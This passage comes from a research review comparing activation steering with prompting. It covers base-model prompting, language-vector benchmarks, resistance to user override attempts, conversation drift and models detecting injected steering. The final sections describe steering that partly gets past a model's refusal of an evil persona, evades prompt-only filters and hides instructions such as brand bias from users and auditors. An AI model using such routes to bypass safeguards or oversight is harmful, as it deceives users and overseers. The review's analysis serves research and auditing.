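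URIAL did less well in a later test. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried it on MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations scored out of 10. For all nine base models, the official tuned version scored higher on average than the base model with URIAL. The difference was tiny for Llama 2 70B (7.20 against 7.11) but large for Llama 3 70B (8.74 against 6.40) and GPT-4 (8.99 against 6.50). Much of the loss came in the second turn, and URIAL's examples have only one turn.

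Adding a second turn to the examples helped a lot on Llama 3.1 8B:

| | First turn | Second turn | Average | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no examples | 6.25 | 5.17 | 5.71 | – |
| URIAL | 6.95 | 5.31 | 6.13 | 18% |
| URIAL with two-turn examples | 7.31 | 6.44 | 6.87 | 51% |
| Official tuned model | 8.27 | 7.73 | 8.00 | – |

On Mistral 7B v0.2, the same change raised the share recovered only from 11% to 21%. Adding more examples helped further, but the gains leveled off after 10 to 30 examples. The best first-turn score on Llama 3.1 8B was 7.81, with six examples. Zhao and colleagues chose three of those six by how much they raised the MT-Bench score itself, so 7.81 is probably slightly too high.

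The base models did surprisingly well with no examples. Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn using greedy decoding and a repetition penalty, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. Its score was much more sensitive to the sampling settings than the tuned model's was. Some apparent failures to follow instructions may therefore result from poor sampling settings, which are easy to change.

Base models also copy whatever pattern the examples set, including a bad one. When Zhao and colleagues kept six examples but matched each answer to the wrong question, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell to 2.13 because the model continued the pattern of answers that don't fit their questions.

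### Who still needs to steer a base model

Most products use an instruction-tuned model, so the question hardly arises for them. Someone who can edit a base model's activations also has its weights, and can usually fine-tune it or download the official chat version instead.

Base models that follow instructions poorly still matter to developers who want to test a model partway through pretraining. Lin and colleagues point out that tuning every checkpoint first would make this slow. These models also matter to researchers who want to know what pretraining taught a model, and to users who want something that tuning damaged. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, prompting with URIAL was enough for Mistral 7B to answer correctly that Facebook's parent company had changed its name, while the tuned version answered that it had not.

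The evidence lacks a direct comparison on a base model between a vector and a good few-shot prompt, both made from the same examples. Venhoff and colleagues' model pairs would suit this test. Researchers could prompt Qwen2.5-32B with a few solutions written by ORZ-32B, including their checks and changes of direction, followed by a new problem. They would derive the vectors from the same solutions and apply them without running the thinking model alongside to decide when to steer. Both methods would use their best sampling settings.

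It would also be worth testing a steering vector together with examples in the prompt. Gröger and colleagues found that the activation changes caused by examples in a prompt depend more on the input than those caused by LoRA, so a constant vector may add something that the examples don't. On MATH500, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scores 61% without steering and 82% with it. If a few worked solutions in the prompt raised the unsteered score to about 80%, that would suggest the model failed to reason at length because the original prompt was poorly chosen, and little of the improvement would depend on steering.

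## Does steering keep a multilingual model in the right language?

A developer who wants answers in German can write "Answer in German". Unlike an author's style, this target needs no further description, and chat models are trained to follow such requests. Comparing prompting and steering on output language therefore mostly tests whether the model complies. Researchers call it language confusion when a model answers in a language other than the one the user requested or wrote in.

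### Measuring language confusion

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Language Confusion Benchmark, which covers 15 languages. It checks whether a model that is asked a question in Arabic, for example, answers entirely in English, writes some lines in English, or puts an English word in an Arabic sentence. The benchmark has 2,600 monolingual prompts, which should be answered in the language of the question, and 4,500 cross-lingual prompts, which ask in English for an answer in another language.

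Software identifies the language of each line, and the researchers calculate two pass rates:

line-level pass rate = answers with no wrong-language line / all answers

word-level pass rate = answers with no wrong-language line or word / answers with no wrong-language line

Suppose 80 of 100 answers have every line in Arabic, and 72 of those 80 contain no stray English words. The line-level rate is 80% and the word-level rate is 90%. These are some of the line-level results:

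| | Monolingual | Cross-lingual |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 46.0% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 99.0% | 81.4% |
| Command R | 98.6% | 68.1% |
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 92.4% |

Llama got much better from one version to the next without any steering. Marchisio and colleagues started from the base version of Command R, a 35-billion-parameter Cohere model, to see what training and examples contribute.

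| Command R base model | Monolingual | Cross-lingual |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 86.2% | 1.1% |
| One example in the prompt | 94.1% | 90.7% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Fine-tuned on English instructions | 77.8% | 78.3% |
| Fine-tuned on 90% English, 10% other languages | 98.3% | 78.2% |

The examples were in languages other than the target, so they showed the model the kind of task but not which language to write in. Fine-tuning only on English made monolingual confusion worse, while including a small share of other languages in the fine-tuning data nearly eliminated it.

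Examples can also cause confusion. On the finished Command R, adding one example raised the cross-lingual rate from 68.1% to 82.9% but lowered the monolingual rate from 98.6% to 68.3%. Command R passed about 85% of the time when the language request was a separate sentence, and 69% when it was part of the task, as in "Write an essay in Korean". Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0 raised its monolingual word-level rate from 86.5% to 97.2%. A developer can adjust the examples, wording and temperature before trying steering.

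### Why the language might be separable from the content

A language vector should work if the model represents what to say separately from which language to say it in. Schut, Gal and Farquhar found signs of this separation in four models of 27 billion parameters or more in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025). They decoded the residual stream at each layer to see which word it was closest to. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared at intermediate layers before the French ones. Small grammatical words such as "du" mostly didn't appear in English first.

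When the models wrote Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 41% of words in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages, and for 71% in Gemma-2-27B, which was trained mainly on English. Schut and colleagues also found that steering vectors for topics such as animals worked best when made from English text, even if the output was in another language.

They then blended the activations for "The capital of Canada is" with those for the same phrase in another language. Accuracy stayed roughly between its levels in the two languages, and what changed was the language of the answer. The activation seems to be approximately a sum,

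h(Dutch prompt) ≈ h(Ottawa) + h(Dutch)

so replacing the Dutch part with a German one should change the language and leave the fact alone.

### How ReCoVeR makes and applies language vectors

Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, isolated the language part with FLORES-200, a collection of the same sentences in 200 languages. For each language l, they averaged a layer's activations over all sentences and all tokens except the first, which gave a vector v_l. They averaged these vectors over the languages to get a content vector c, and subtracted it:

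r_l = v_l − c

To keep the model in the user's own language, they add r_l, scaled to a fixed length:

h′ = h + α r_l / ‖r_l‖

If the answer should be in a different language from the prompt, they also steer away from the prompt's language:

h′ = h + α (r_target − r_source) / ‖r_target − r_source‖

The content vector cancels in this second formula, so the result is the difference between the two languages' means. For example, suppose the English mean is (5, 2, 0) and the German mean is (5, 0, 2). The direction from English to German is then (0, −2, 2), which leaves the first number, the shared content, unchanged.

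A trained version, ReCoVeR+, adds a correction that can vary with the token:

h″ = h′ + AB[h; r_target; r_source]

The brackets join three vectors end to end, and A and B are small matrices trained on 4,400 translated instructions and answers. In this version, h′ uses r_target − 0.9 r_source, so the direction doesn't become zero when the source and target languages are the same. Both versions edit every layer.

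Sterz and colleagues tested three chat models on three benchmarks, covering 18 languages in all. They compared ReCoVeR with LSI, an earlier method that edits only the dimensions most closely tied to language. The table gives the percentage of output in the right language. The cross-lingual prompts always named the desired language, so the table shows what steering adds to an instruction.

| | Instruction only | With LSI | With ReCoVeR | With ReCoVeR+ |
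|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Language Confusion Benchmark** | | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.0 | 92.9 | 97.9 | 97.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3 | 91.4 | 95.2 | 97.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 81.8 | 80.0 | 94.5 | 96.6 |
| **MultiQ (short questions)** | | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.1 | 33.4 | 93.7 | 91.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.0 | 53.4 | 88.1 | 90.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 35.7 | 41.0 | 76.1 | 83.0 |
| **CrossSum (summaries)** | | | | |
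| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.8 | 46.1 | 96.0 | 98.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.7 | 71.4 | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 51.0 | 50.6 | 85.0 | 88.1 |

Instructions failed far more often on MultiQ because its questions were in languages such as German, Turkish and Swahili, and the models tended to answer in the language of the question. LSI hardly helped because its vectors mainly counteract a drift into English.

Steering also beat few-shot prompting. On the Language Confusion Benchmark, adding five examples to the prompt gave 94.3% on Llama, 92.3% on Qwen and 76.1% on Gemma, all lower than ReCoVeR scored without examples. This is good evidence that a vector can make a small model follow an instruction it would otherwise sometimes ignore. But the researchers tuned the steering strength on 600 practice prompts and didn't tune the instruction. On MultiQ, they used a single short command, such as "Answer in German!",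 translated into the language of the question.

They also removed the instruction and used only the vector to set the language. On Llama and Gemma, the vector alone worked better than the instruction alone. Qwen and Gemma needed twice the steering coefficient without the instruction, which fits Bigelow and colleagues' view that prompts and vectors add to the same total.

### What language steering costs

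Steering can reduce accuracy, which is easiest to see where there was little language confusion to fix. On monolingual MultiQ questions, Llama answered 64.4% correctly without steering, 61.3% with ReCoVeR and 52.8% with LSI. ReCoVeR barely changed accuracy on the other two models. ReCoVeR+ raised it from 61.8% to 66.5% on Qwen and from 38.5% to 47.4% on Gemma, but some of that gain may come from 4,400 extra training examples rather than from the language vectors. The study included no model fine-tuned on the same examples for comparison. On translated MMLU questions, ReCoVeR changed Llama's accuracy by at most 0.4 points, but the answers are single letters, so this test doesn't measure whether steering damages the model's prose.

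On the cross-lingual MultiQ questions, accuracy rose from 16.6% to 25.4% on Llama with ReCoVeR and to 40.6% with ReCoVeR+. These figures count an answer as correct only if it is also in the right language, so they can rise even if the answers get worse. Dividing accuracy by the share of output in the right language gives a rough idea of how good the right-language answers were:

| | Instruction only | With ReCoVeR | With ReCoVeR+ |
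|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 27% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48% | 36% | 36% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 50% | 36% | 35% |

The fixed vector therefore probably damages some answers while changing their language. Part of the drop may instead occur because steering produces more answers in languages the models handle poorly, such as Basque.

Getting the language right doesn't guarantee a useful answer. When Gemma was asked to summarize Turkish articles in Swahili, ReCoVeR raised the share of output in Swahili from 0% to 41%, but the summaries' word overlap with the reference stayed at 0.05. One of Llama's steered French answers was understandable but ungrammatical. Mixed scripts don't seem to be a major side effect of steering, because ReCoVeR maintained or improved the word-level pass rate.

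Steering with language vectors can also raise accuracy. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports gains across 19 languages and three models when the prompt contained worked examples in English.

### When the instruction works better

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests prompts and steering vectors separately. It has 70 questions in each of 32 languages, which gives 2,240 questions for each target language. The score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of answers in the target language and a percentage for their relevance to the question.

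| | Llama-3.1-8B | Aya-Expanse-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in English | 67.7 | 90.2 |
| Instruction in the target language | 67.3 | 88.9 |
| Difference of means | 84.5 | 83.1 |
| Edits to language-specific neurons | 80.1 | 84.2 |

Steering clearly outperformed prompting on Llama but did worse than prompting on Aya, a model designed for multilingual use. The wording of the prompt doesn't explain much of the result on Llama. For Danish, the better of the two instructions scored 33 points higher than the other, but using the better one for every language would raise prompting's average only to about 70.

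Llama did worst in English, responding in it only 3.7% of the time when told to. One question in 32 was already in English, so a model that ignored the instruction and always replied in the question's language would have scored about 3.1%. On MultiQ, Llama responded in English on request only 11.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% for Qwen and 98.1% for Gemma. Aya complied 89.1% of the time on *CLaS-Bench*. Llama apparently has a strong tendency to match the user's language, which competes with the instruction, and steering weakens that tendency.

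The vectors did badly in languages with little training data. On Llama, the English instruction scored 80.3 for Georgian, 83.8 for Swahili and 68.7 for Maltese, while the difference-of-means vectors scored 32.9, 49.8 and 15.6. The researchers made each vector from 10 million tokens, so a shortage of examples is an unlikely cause. The model may lack a clear direction for languages that were rare in its training data.

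Whether steering beats prompting can also depend on the task. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) built steering vectors from a few sparse autoencoder features that were active on one language but not on random tokens, and tested them on Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. On translation from English, naming the language in the prompt scored 30.8 on a measure that combines use of the right language with translation quality, and the vectors scored 21.8. On questions about an English passage, the vectors scored 19.4 and the prompt scored 10.8, which was worse than the 13.2 for no language control.

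Wong and colleagues suggest that the long English passage makes the model more likely to respond in English, and the prompted models' answers were almost entirely in English. But the prompt named the language only at the end of its opening instruction, before the passage. Since Command R did worse when the language request was part of the task, a fairer test would also put "Answer in German" on its own line after the passage.

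### Choosing the layer

A layer where all languages look alike offers no direction for changing between them. In a layer where they have nothing in common, an edit might change the language but damage the content. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) proposes a rule for finding a layer between these extremes without trying every one. It takes the steering vectors for 21 languages, calculates how strongly each pair correlates, and finds the eigenvalues λ of the resulting matrix. The shared part f and the language-specific part s are

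f = λ_max / Σλ, s = 1 − f

The rule picks layers where both equal 0.5. If every pair had the same correlation ρ, f would be (1 + 20ρ) / 21, which equals 0.5 at ρ = 0.475. With only three languages, f would equal 0.5 at ρ = 0.25, so the chosen layer can depend on how many languages the researchers include. They describe 0.5 as a working definition of balance, not as the best cutoff.

The rule picked layers 14 and 23 in Gemma-2-9B and layers 13 to 15 in Llama-3.1-8B. These gave the best overall tradeoff between language control and quality when the vector's language differed from the prompt's. When the languages matched, Llama did best at later layers and Gemma at earlier ones. Sparse autoencoders trained on all 21 languages steered better than English-only ones, clearly on Gemma and slightly on Llama. The study compares steering methods with each other, so it doesn't show whether any of them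 outperform prompting.

Other experiments fit the rule less well. In *CLaS-Bench*, the difference of means worked best at layer 20 on Llama and layer 4 on Aya. When Sterz and colleagues left out one layer at a time on Qwen, performance fell most without either of the first two layers or some of the last ones. The rule may save time with sparse autoencoders, but it is a doubtful guide for other vectors.

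### How often current models still fail

Larger and newer models need this help much less. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested two open-weight models, Qwen 3.5 397B and Llama 4 Maverick, and three closed ones, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Opus 4.6, in 203 languages. Most of their short stories and conversations were in the requested language. In longer writing, tested in 141 languages, all five models scored at or near the maximum in the languages with the most resources. The models differed clearly only in the languages with the fewest resources, where they usually wrote something wrong instead of refusing. Language vectors have so far worked worst in these languages, at least on small models.

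Mukherjee and colleagues also estimate that ChatGPT answers in the wrong language more than 40 million times a day. They multiply 2 billion daily queries by a failure rate of about 2%, which was measured on the Language Confusion Benchmark with GPT-4o, an older model. Requests to change language are probably less common in ordinary use than in the benchmark.

Small open-weight models can still easily slip into the wrong language. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026), one irrelevant Hindi sentence before a factual question made Llama-3.1-8B answer in Hindi script 58% of the time. Of 148 switched answers that had been correct without the Hindi sentence, 120 were still correct. Llama usually still gave the right fact but in the wrong language, which is the kind of error a language vector should fix. The other four models instead declined to answer more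 often.

Steering with a vector also requires software to determine the target language. *OLA* (2026) describes models that switch language partway through an answer when users mix Korean and English. A prompt can tell the model to "answer in Korean but keep technical terms in English" for such users, whereas a Korean vector might make the model translate those terms too.

Software can detect most languages with little compute, so a developer can also filter outputs by language and retry failures, as with banned words. If attempts are independent, one retry would reduce Llama's failure rate on the Language Confusion Benchmark from 9% to 0.8%. On MultiQ, where its failure rate is 67%, three attempts would all fail 30% of the time, so steering would be more useful there. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) offers another alternative that needs no fine-tuning.

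## Does control that is not written in the prompt hold up better?

A developer's prompt is text in the model's context, alongside the user's messages. A user may get the model to repeat the prompt, tell the model to ignore it, or continue the conversation until the prompt has little influence. During a test, telling the model that it isn't being tested can reveal that it is. A steering vector should avoid these problems because it adds no words to the conversation, but each advantage needs its own evidence. A contrary sentence in the prompt may still override a vector that nobody can read.

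### Training a vector to add or remove a concept

The most direct evidence on contrary instructions comes from tests of Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), the training method that Wu recommends for more robust vectors. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RePS and tested it on four Gemma chat models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. For each concept, they used 72 requests, each with an ordinary answer y and an answer yᶜ that includes the concept.

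RePS trains a single vector w in two directions. When the software adds w to the activations, with a positive coefficient picked at random, the model should favor yᶜ. When it removes w, the model should favor y. Removal follows the formula

h′ = h − (max(0, h·w) / (w·w)) w

This subtracts an activation's component along the concept direction w only if that component is positive, whereas ordinary projection removal subtracts it regardless of sign. If w = (1, 0), the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4), but (−1, 4) stays the same because it already points away from the concept.

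Two margins measure how strongly the edited model favors the right answer:

Δ₊ = β₊ · log p(yᶜ | w added) / |yᶜ| − log p(y | w added) / |y|

Δ₋ = β₋ · log p(y | w removed) / |y| − log p(yᶜ | w removed) / |yᶜ|

Here |y| is the number of tokens in y, which keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they are long. The weight β₊ is the larger of 1 and log p(y) − log p(yᶜ) in the unedited model, and β₋ is the same with y and yᶜ swapped. Training pushes both margins up by minimizing −log σ(Δ₊) − log σ(Δ₋), where σ is the S-shaped function from Rana's curve.

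Suppose the unedited model assigns a log-probability of −40 to an ordinary answer about programming and −100 to a version that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. Then β₊ is 60, so raising the average log-probability of the bridge answer's tokens counts 60 times as much as lowering the average for the ordinary answer's tokens by the same amount. In the other direction, the weight is 1 because the model already prefers the ordinary answer.

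"Reference-free" means that the formula doesn't penalize the steered model for departing from the unedited one. An earlier method, BiPO, includes this penalty. On the Gemma 2 models, BiPO vectors scored at most 0.22 out of 2 for adding AXBENCH concepts, compared with 0.61 to 0.89 for RePS vectors. Prompts still beat RePS vectors in five of six settings, including the 27B model (1.547 against 1.269).

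### When a user contradicts the instruction

Wu and colleagues then used the same vectors to suppress a concept by applying them with negative coefficients. They scored answers as AXBENCH does, but gave points for the absence of the concept instead of its presence.

The first test used AXBENCH concepts. It involved no deliberate attack, but a language model had rewritten the requests to invite the concept. The prompting baseline was a system prompt from GPT-4o-mini that told the model to avoid the concept. In the second test, users told the model to ignore its system prompt. This test covered 20 behaviors that software can check, similar to the format instructions in IFEval. In the table, the system prompt comes before the user's request.

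| | Invited: prompt | Invited: vector | Contradicted: prompt | Contradicted: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 1.397 | 1.205 | 0.774 | 0.808 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 1.396 | 0.929 | 0.774 | 0.557 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.447 | 1.100 | 0.561 | 0.952 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 1.431 | 0.834 | 0.561 | 0.518 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 1.297 | 1.035 | 0.427 | 0.870 |
| Gemma-3-27B, layer 24 | 1.258 | 1.031 | 0.275 | 0.734 |

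Prompting suppressed concepts better than the vector in every setting of the first test. When users contradicted the system prompt, the vector at its best layer did better than prompting, and its lead grew from 0.03 on the 2B model to 0.46 on the 27B model. The tests use different concepts and scoring, so scores can't be compared between them, and the vector's fall from 1.031 to 0.734 on the 27B model doesn't measure the effect of the contradiction.

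Steering's lead over prompting grew because the prompts became less effective. Wu and colleagues point out that a model that is better at following instructions is also better at following an instruction to ignore earlier ones. Placing the system prompt after the user's request weakened it further, with scores of 0.171 on the 12B model and 0.135 on the 27B model.

This is good evidence that a vector can withstand a contradiction that overrides a plain prompt, but the result depends on the layer. At the later layer of both Gemma 2 models, the prompt worked better than the vector even when users contradicted the prompt. The result may also not carry over to models trained to rank a developer's instructions above a user's. A vector can also get in the way of legitimate exceptions. One that suppresses phone numbers would also work against giving out an emergency number, whereas a prompt can include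 an exception for emergencies.

Users can also push a model to break an instruction by giving it examples. In a test on Gemma-3-12B, the researchers filled the prompt with many questions and answers that broke the rule. The vector did much better than a system prompt placed before the user's text, and about as well as one placed after it. Placing the system prompt after the text had worked worst against direct contradiction, so neither position worked well against both kinds of pressure.

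According to Wu and colleagues, the model also tends to reveal information from a system prompt placed after the request. A steering vector contains no text for the model to repeat, but users may still work out a rule from what the model never does. Keeping the exact wording secret matters most when the wording itself is sensitive, such as when it names an unreleased product.

### When the prompt describes a different personality

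Text can also override a steering vector without any attack. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a Big Five personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. They used linear regression to find directions that predicted the scores, then steered the model along them while it picked the five statements that suited it best from five extraverted ones, such as "I am the life of the party", and five introverted ones.

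Frising and Balcells found that raising the coefficient of their most reliable vector moved the choices steadily from introverted to extraverted. But when the system prompt also described an extraverted character, the vector had no visible effect at any coefficient they tried. They suggest that instructions in language take precedence over edits to activations.

Bigelow and colleagues' formula offers a simpler explanation. It adds the effects of text and steering to the same log-odds, so the vector could shift the log-odds equally with or without the description, yet change the choices much less with it. Suppose the description adds 8 to the log-odds of an extraverted choice and the strongest usable vector subtracts 3. Without the description, the vector lowers the chance of that choice from 50% to about 5%. With the description, the chance falls only from 99.97% to 99.3%, a difference too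 small to notice in a handful of choices.

The edit may also have been weak. Frising and Balcells added the vector only at the last token of the input, whereas the description was available to the model at every token of its answer. They couldn't just raise the coefficient, because the output turned to gibberish above 0.4.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* shows that steering can override a contrary system prompt on the same Llama model. In its honesty test, the system prompt assigned the model a role, described a mistake it had made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and told it to deflect questions about the mistake. Steering at the best layers raised honesty to between 62 and 77 out of 100, with coherence at 87 to 89. On MASK, a benchmark whose prompts push the model to lie, the best method raised the honesty score from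 53.6% to 81.2%.

These vectors had an advantage over the personality vectors because the researchers made them by contrasting the model's answers under honest and dishonest system prompts. Each vector therefore pointed directly away from the contrary prompt's effect. The researchers also tried many layers and strengths. The study shows that a vector can overcome a contrary prompt, but it didn't test whether a second written instruction to be honest would have done as well.

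### How prompts and vectors hold up in long conversations

An instruction's share of the model's attention tends to shrink as a conversation grows. If the model attended equally to every token, a 90-token instruction would get 18% of the attention in a 500-token conversation and 1.8% in a 5,000-token one. Real attention is far from even, but instructions still lose influence as the conversation continues. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues that found significant drift within eight rounds.

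Restating the instructions can make a model follow them again. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B exceeded a word limit in its second and third replies as conflicting requests about style accumulated, while GPT-4.1 kept to the limit. When the researchers restated the original rules at the fourth turn, the Llama model immediately complied again.

A steering vector shouldn't fade in this way, because the software adds it at full strength to every new token. But its effect can build up and become too strong. To avoid repeating work, a model stores numbers for each token it has processed in the key-value cache. If steering is on while the model processes a token, the stored numbers include the effect of steering. The model then uses those numbers to process later tokens, which are also steered directly.

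Suppose each reply gets a push of 1 from its own steering, plus half of the previous reply's total push through the cache. The pushes are then 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. A coefficient that worked well on single questions would eventually act almost twice as strongly, and the model's prose might become less coherent.

*Improving Activation Steering*, which summarizes the 2026 paper *Prompt–Activation Duality*, reports this kind of damage on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With ordinary persona steering, coherence fell by an average of 18.6 points over the conversation, while prompting stayed stable under the same conditions. Steering again improved when its edits became more like a prompt's. The researchers extracted the steering signal from what a system prompt contributes to the attention layers and applied it there to selected tokens, which reduced the drop to 1.9 points and raised expression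 of the trait at the tenth turn from 78.0% to 93.1%.

The honesty and compassion experiments on Llama-3.3-70B fit this account. All three steering methods maintained the desired trait against a contrary system prompt, over 5 turns for honesty and 10 for compassion. But the constant vector produced the most repeated text, and in the compassion conversations the text also became less coherent. The other two methods edit a token only if its activation falls on the wrong side of a boundary. For example, with a boundary of 2 and a target of 5, one of them would move an activation of 1 to 5 and leave an activation of 3 alone. If the cache has already pushed a token's activation across the boundary, these methods don't edit it further, which may be why they held up better.

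Not every prompt stays stable. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tested Qwen3-8B in 20-turn conversations on five AXBENCH concepts, keeping the steered cache throughout. The figures are the percentage of replies that were fluent and expressed the concept.

| | First turn | Last turn |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 91% | 71% |
| Filtered vector | 93% | 80% |
| Difference of means | 36% | 10% |

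The filtered vector comes from the researchers' method that still worked when most examples shared a topic. It expressed the concept more often by the end (98% of replies, up from 95%), so its losses came from reduced fluency. The prompt stayed fluent but expressed the concept less often. The difference of means, the simplest vector, often produced repetitive loops. With only five concepts tested, the filtered vector's 9-point lead over the prompt at the end is weak evidence that it works better, but the difference of means clearly failed.

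*DIAL* (2026) is a more informative comparison because it includes reminders. DIAL is a small network that steers toward a written instruction at a chosen strength, and it learns from contrastive decoding, the method behind the style sliders. The researchers turned the ten requests for each of 100 AXBENCH-style concepts into one conversation with Gemma-2-9B. These are the concept scores, out of 2:

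| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt in the first message only | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| DIAL at every token | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 |
| Prompt in every message | – | – | 1.27 |
| Prompt in every message, plus DIAL | – | – | 1.62 |

The one-time prompt lost more than half its effect by the second turn, a drop too sudden to come from gradual dilution. The prompt was part of the first user message, so the model may have applied it only to that request. A system prompt would probably last longer, as one did on Qwen3-8B.

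Repeating the prompt in every message worked much better than DIAL alone. When the researchers retrained DIAL with earlier conversation turns in half of its examples, its overall score, which includes relevance and fluency, stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout. The repeated prompt scored about the same, 1.34, at the tenth turn. Steering's advantage in long conversations is therefore mostly over prompts that aren't repeated. Repeating a 93-token prompt ten times uses only 930 tokens.

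### Can the model tell that someone is steering it?

Testers who use a steering vector to suppress a model's evaluation awareness rely on the model not detecting the vector. Steering is rare outside research and testing, so a model that detected it would have strong evidence that it was being tested, perhaps stronger than the evidence it would get from a sentence in the prompt denying the test.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic told Claude models that someone might inject "thoughts" into their activations, and asked whether they noticed any. After he injected a vector made from text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an unexpected thought related to loudness or shouting. It did so at the start of its answer, before its own text could have given the concept away. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed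 and named injected concepts about 20% of the time. The other models were less capable and did so less often, so newer models may do better.

A related experiment suggests that steering can also make a model mistake outside interference for its own choice. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's answer where it didn't belong. The model normally called this an accident. But when Lindsey also injected a vector for "bread" into the activations before that word, the model said it had intended the word.

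The 20% figure may underestimate what models detect internally. *Latent Introspection* (2026) repeated the test on an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. It found a signal of the injection inside the model, but the signal weakened in the final layers before it could reach the answer. The researchers steered the model only while it processed the first turn, so the signal could persist only through the cache. Turning steering off before asking a question therefore doesn't remove every trace of it.

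*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes experiments by Lederman and Mahowald in which open-weight models often detected that a concept had been injected but made up which one it was. The models' success at detection may come partly from a simple cue, since a model assigns ordinary text a lower probability when a vector is pushing it toward another subject.

Models can learn to detect steering far more reliably. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open-weight models to report whether a concept had been injected and, if so, which one. They trained on 500 concepts and tested on 121 others. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, named the concept 71.2% of the time and raised no false alarms on unsteered inputs.

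The researchers then checked whether these models could resist steering. They steered five of them toward wrong answers to 150 factual questions, at six strengths, and measured how often the models gave the intended wrong answer.

| | Detection before training | Detection after | Steered to the wrong answer before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
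| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

Every model became easier to steer after fine-tuning. Part of the reason is that strong steering made the original models incoherent, and incoherent answers didn't count as the intended wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent, whereas the fine-tuned version stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer more often. But even without steering, fine-tuning raised Qwen 2.5 32B's compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23%.

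So a model that detects steering doesn't automatically resist it. But Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained their models to report steering, not to resist it, and training for resistance might give a different result. A model also doesn't need to detect the vector to resist it, since McKenzie and colleagues' steered models sometimes corrected themselves after writing something off topic.

The trained detectors were also specific. On Gemma 2 9B, detection rates were at least 64% for vectors made by averaging or by fitting a classifier or regression, which pointed in similar directions to those used in training. The rate was 1% for the direction along which activations varied most, and zero for a random direction. Testers can't easily avoid detection by switching to directions of greatest variation, because Frising and Balcells found that these didn't steer personality reliably, so the vectors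 that work may tend to be the ones a trained model can detect.

A steered model that can identify an injected concept might also reveal it when a user asks whether anything is influencing the model. This would undo the secrecy that makes steering attractive in products. For now, this is much less likely than a leaked prompt, because models that haven't been trained to detect steering rarely do so, and they often misidentify what they detect.

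### What users and auditors cannot see

Hiding an instruction from users can protect a developer but also work against the users. Someone who gets a shopping assistant to reveal its system prompt may learn that it was told to recommend the shop's own brand. If the shop steers the model instead, the user has no instruction to find. An auditor with full access would find a vector of several thousand numbers and a coefficient, and would have to run the model to learn what they do. The vector's label may not cover all of its effects, as with the persona vectors that also changed whether a model refused harmful requests.

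Steering can also bypass safeguards that read text. *DIAL* notes that a filter that inspects only prompts would miss an instruction delivered by steering. In its tests, Phi-4-14B refused to adopt an evil persona when the prompt asked for one and scored 0 out of 100 for the trait. With steering alone, it scored 24.4. Combining steering with the written request gave a score of at most 0.4, so the written request seems to have triggered a refusal that steering alone partly avoided.

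The researchers recommend checking the instruction, controlling who can change the steering settings and filtering the model's output. DIAL's network takes a written instruction as its input, so a developer can log and screen that instruction even though it never enters the prompt. A vector computed as a difference of means has no written instruction, so the closest equivalent would be to keep the examples used to make it, along with its layer and coefficient, for an auditor to inspect.

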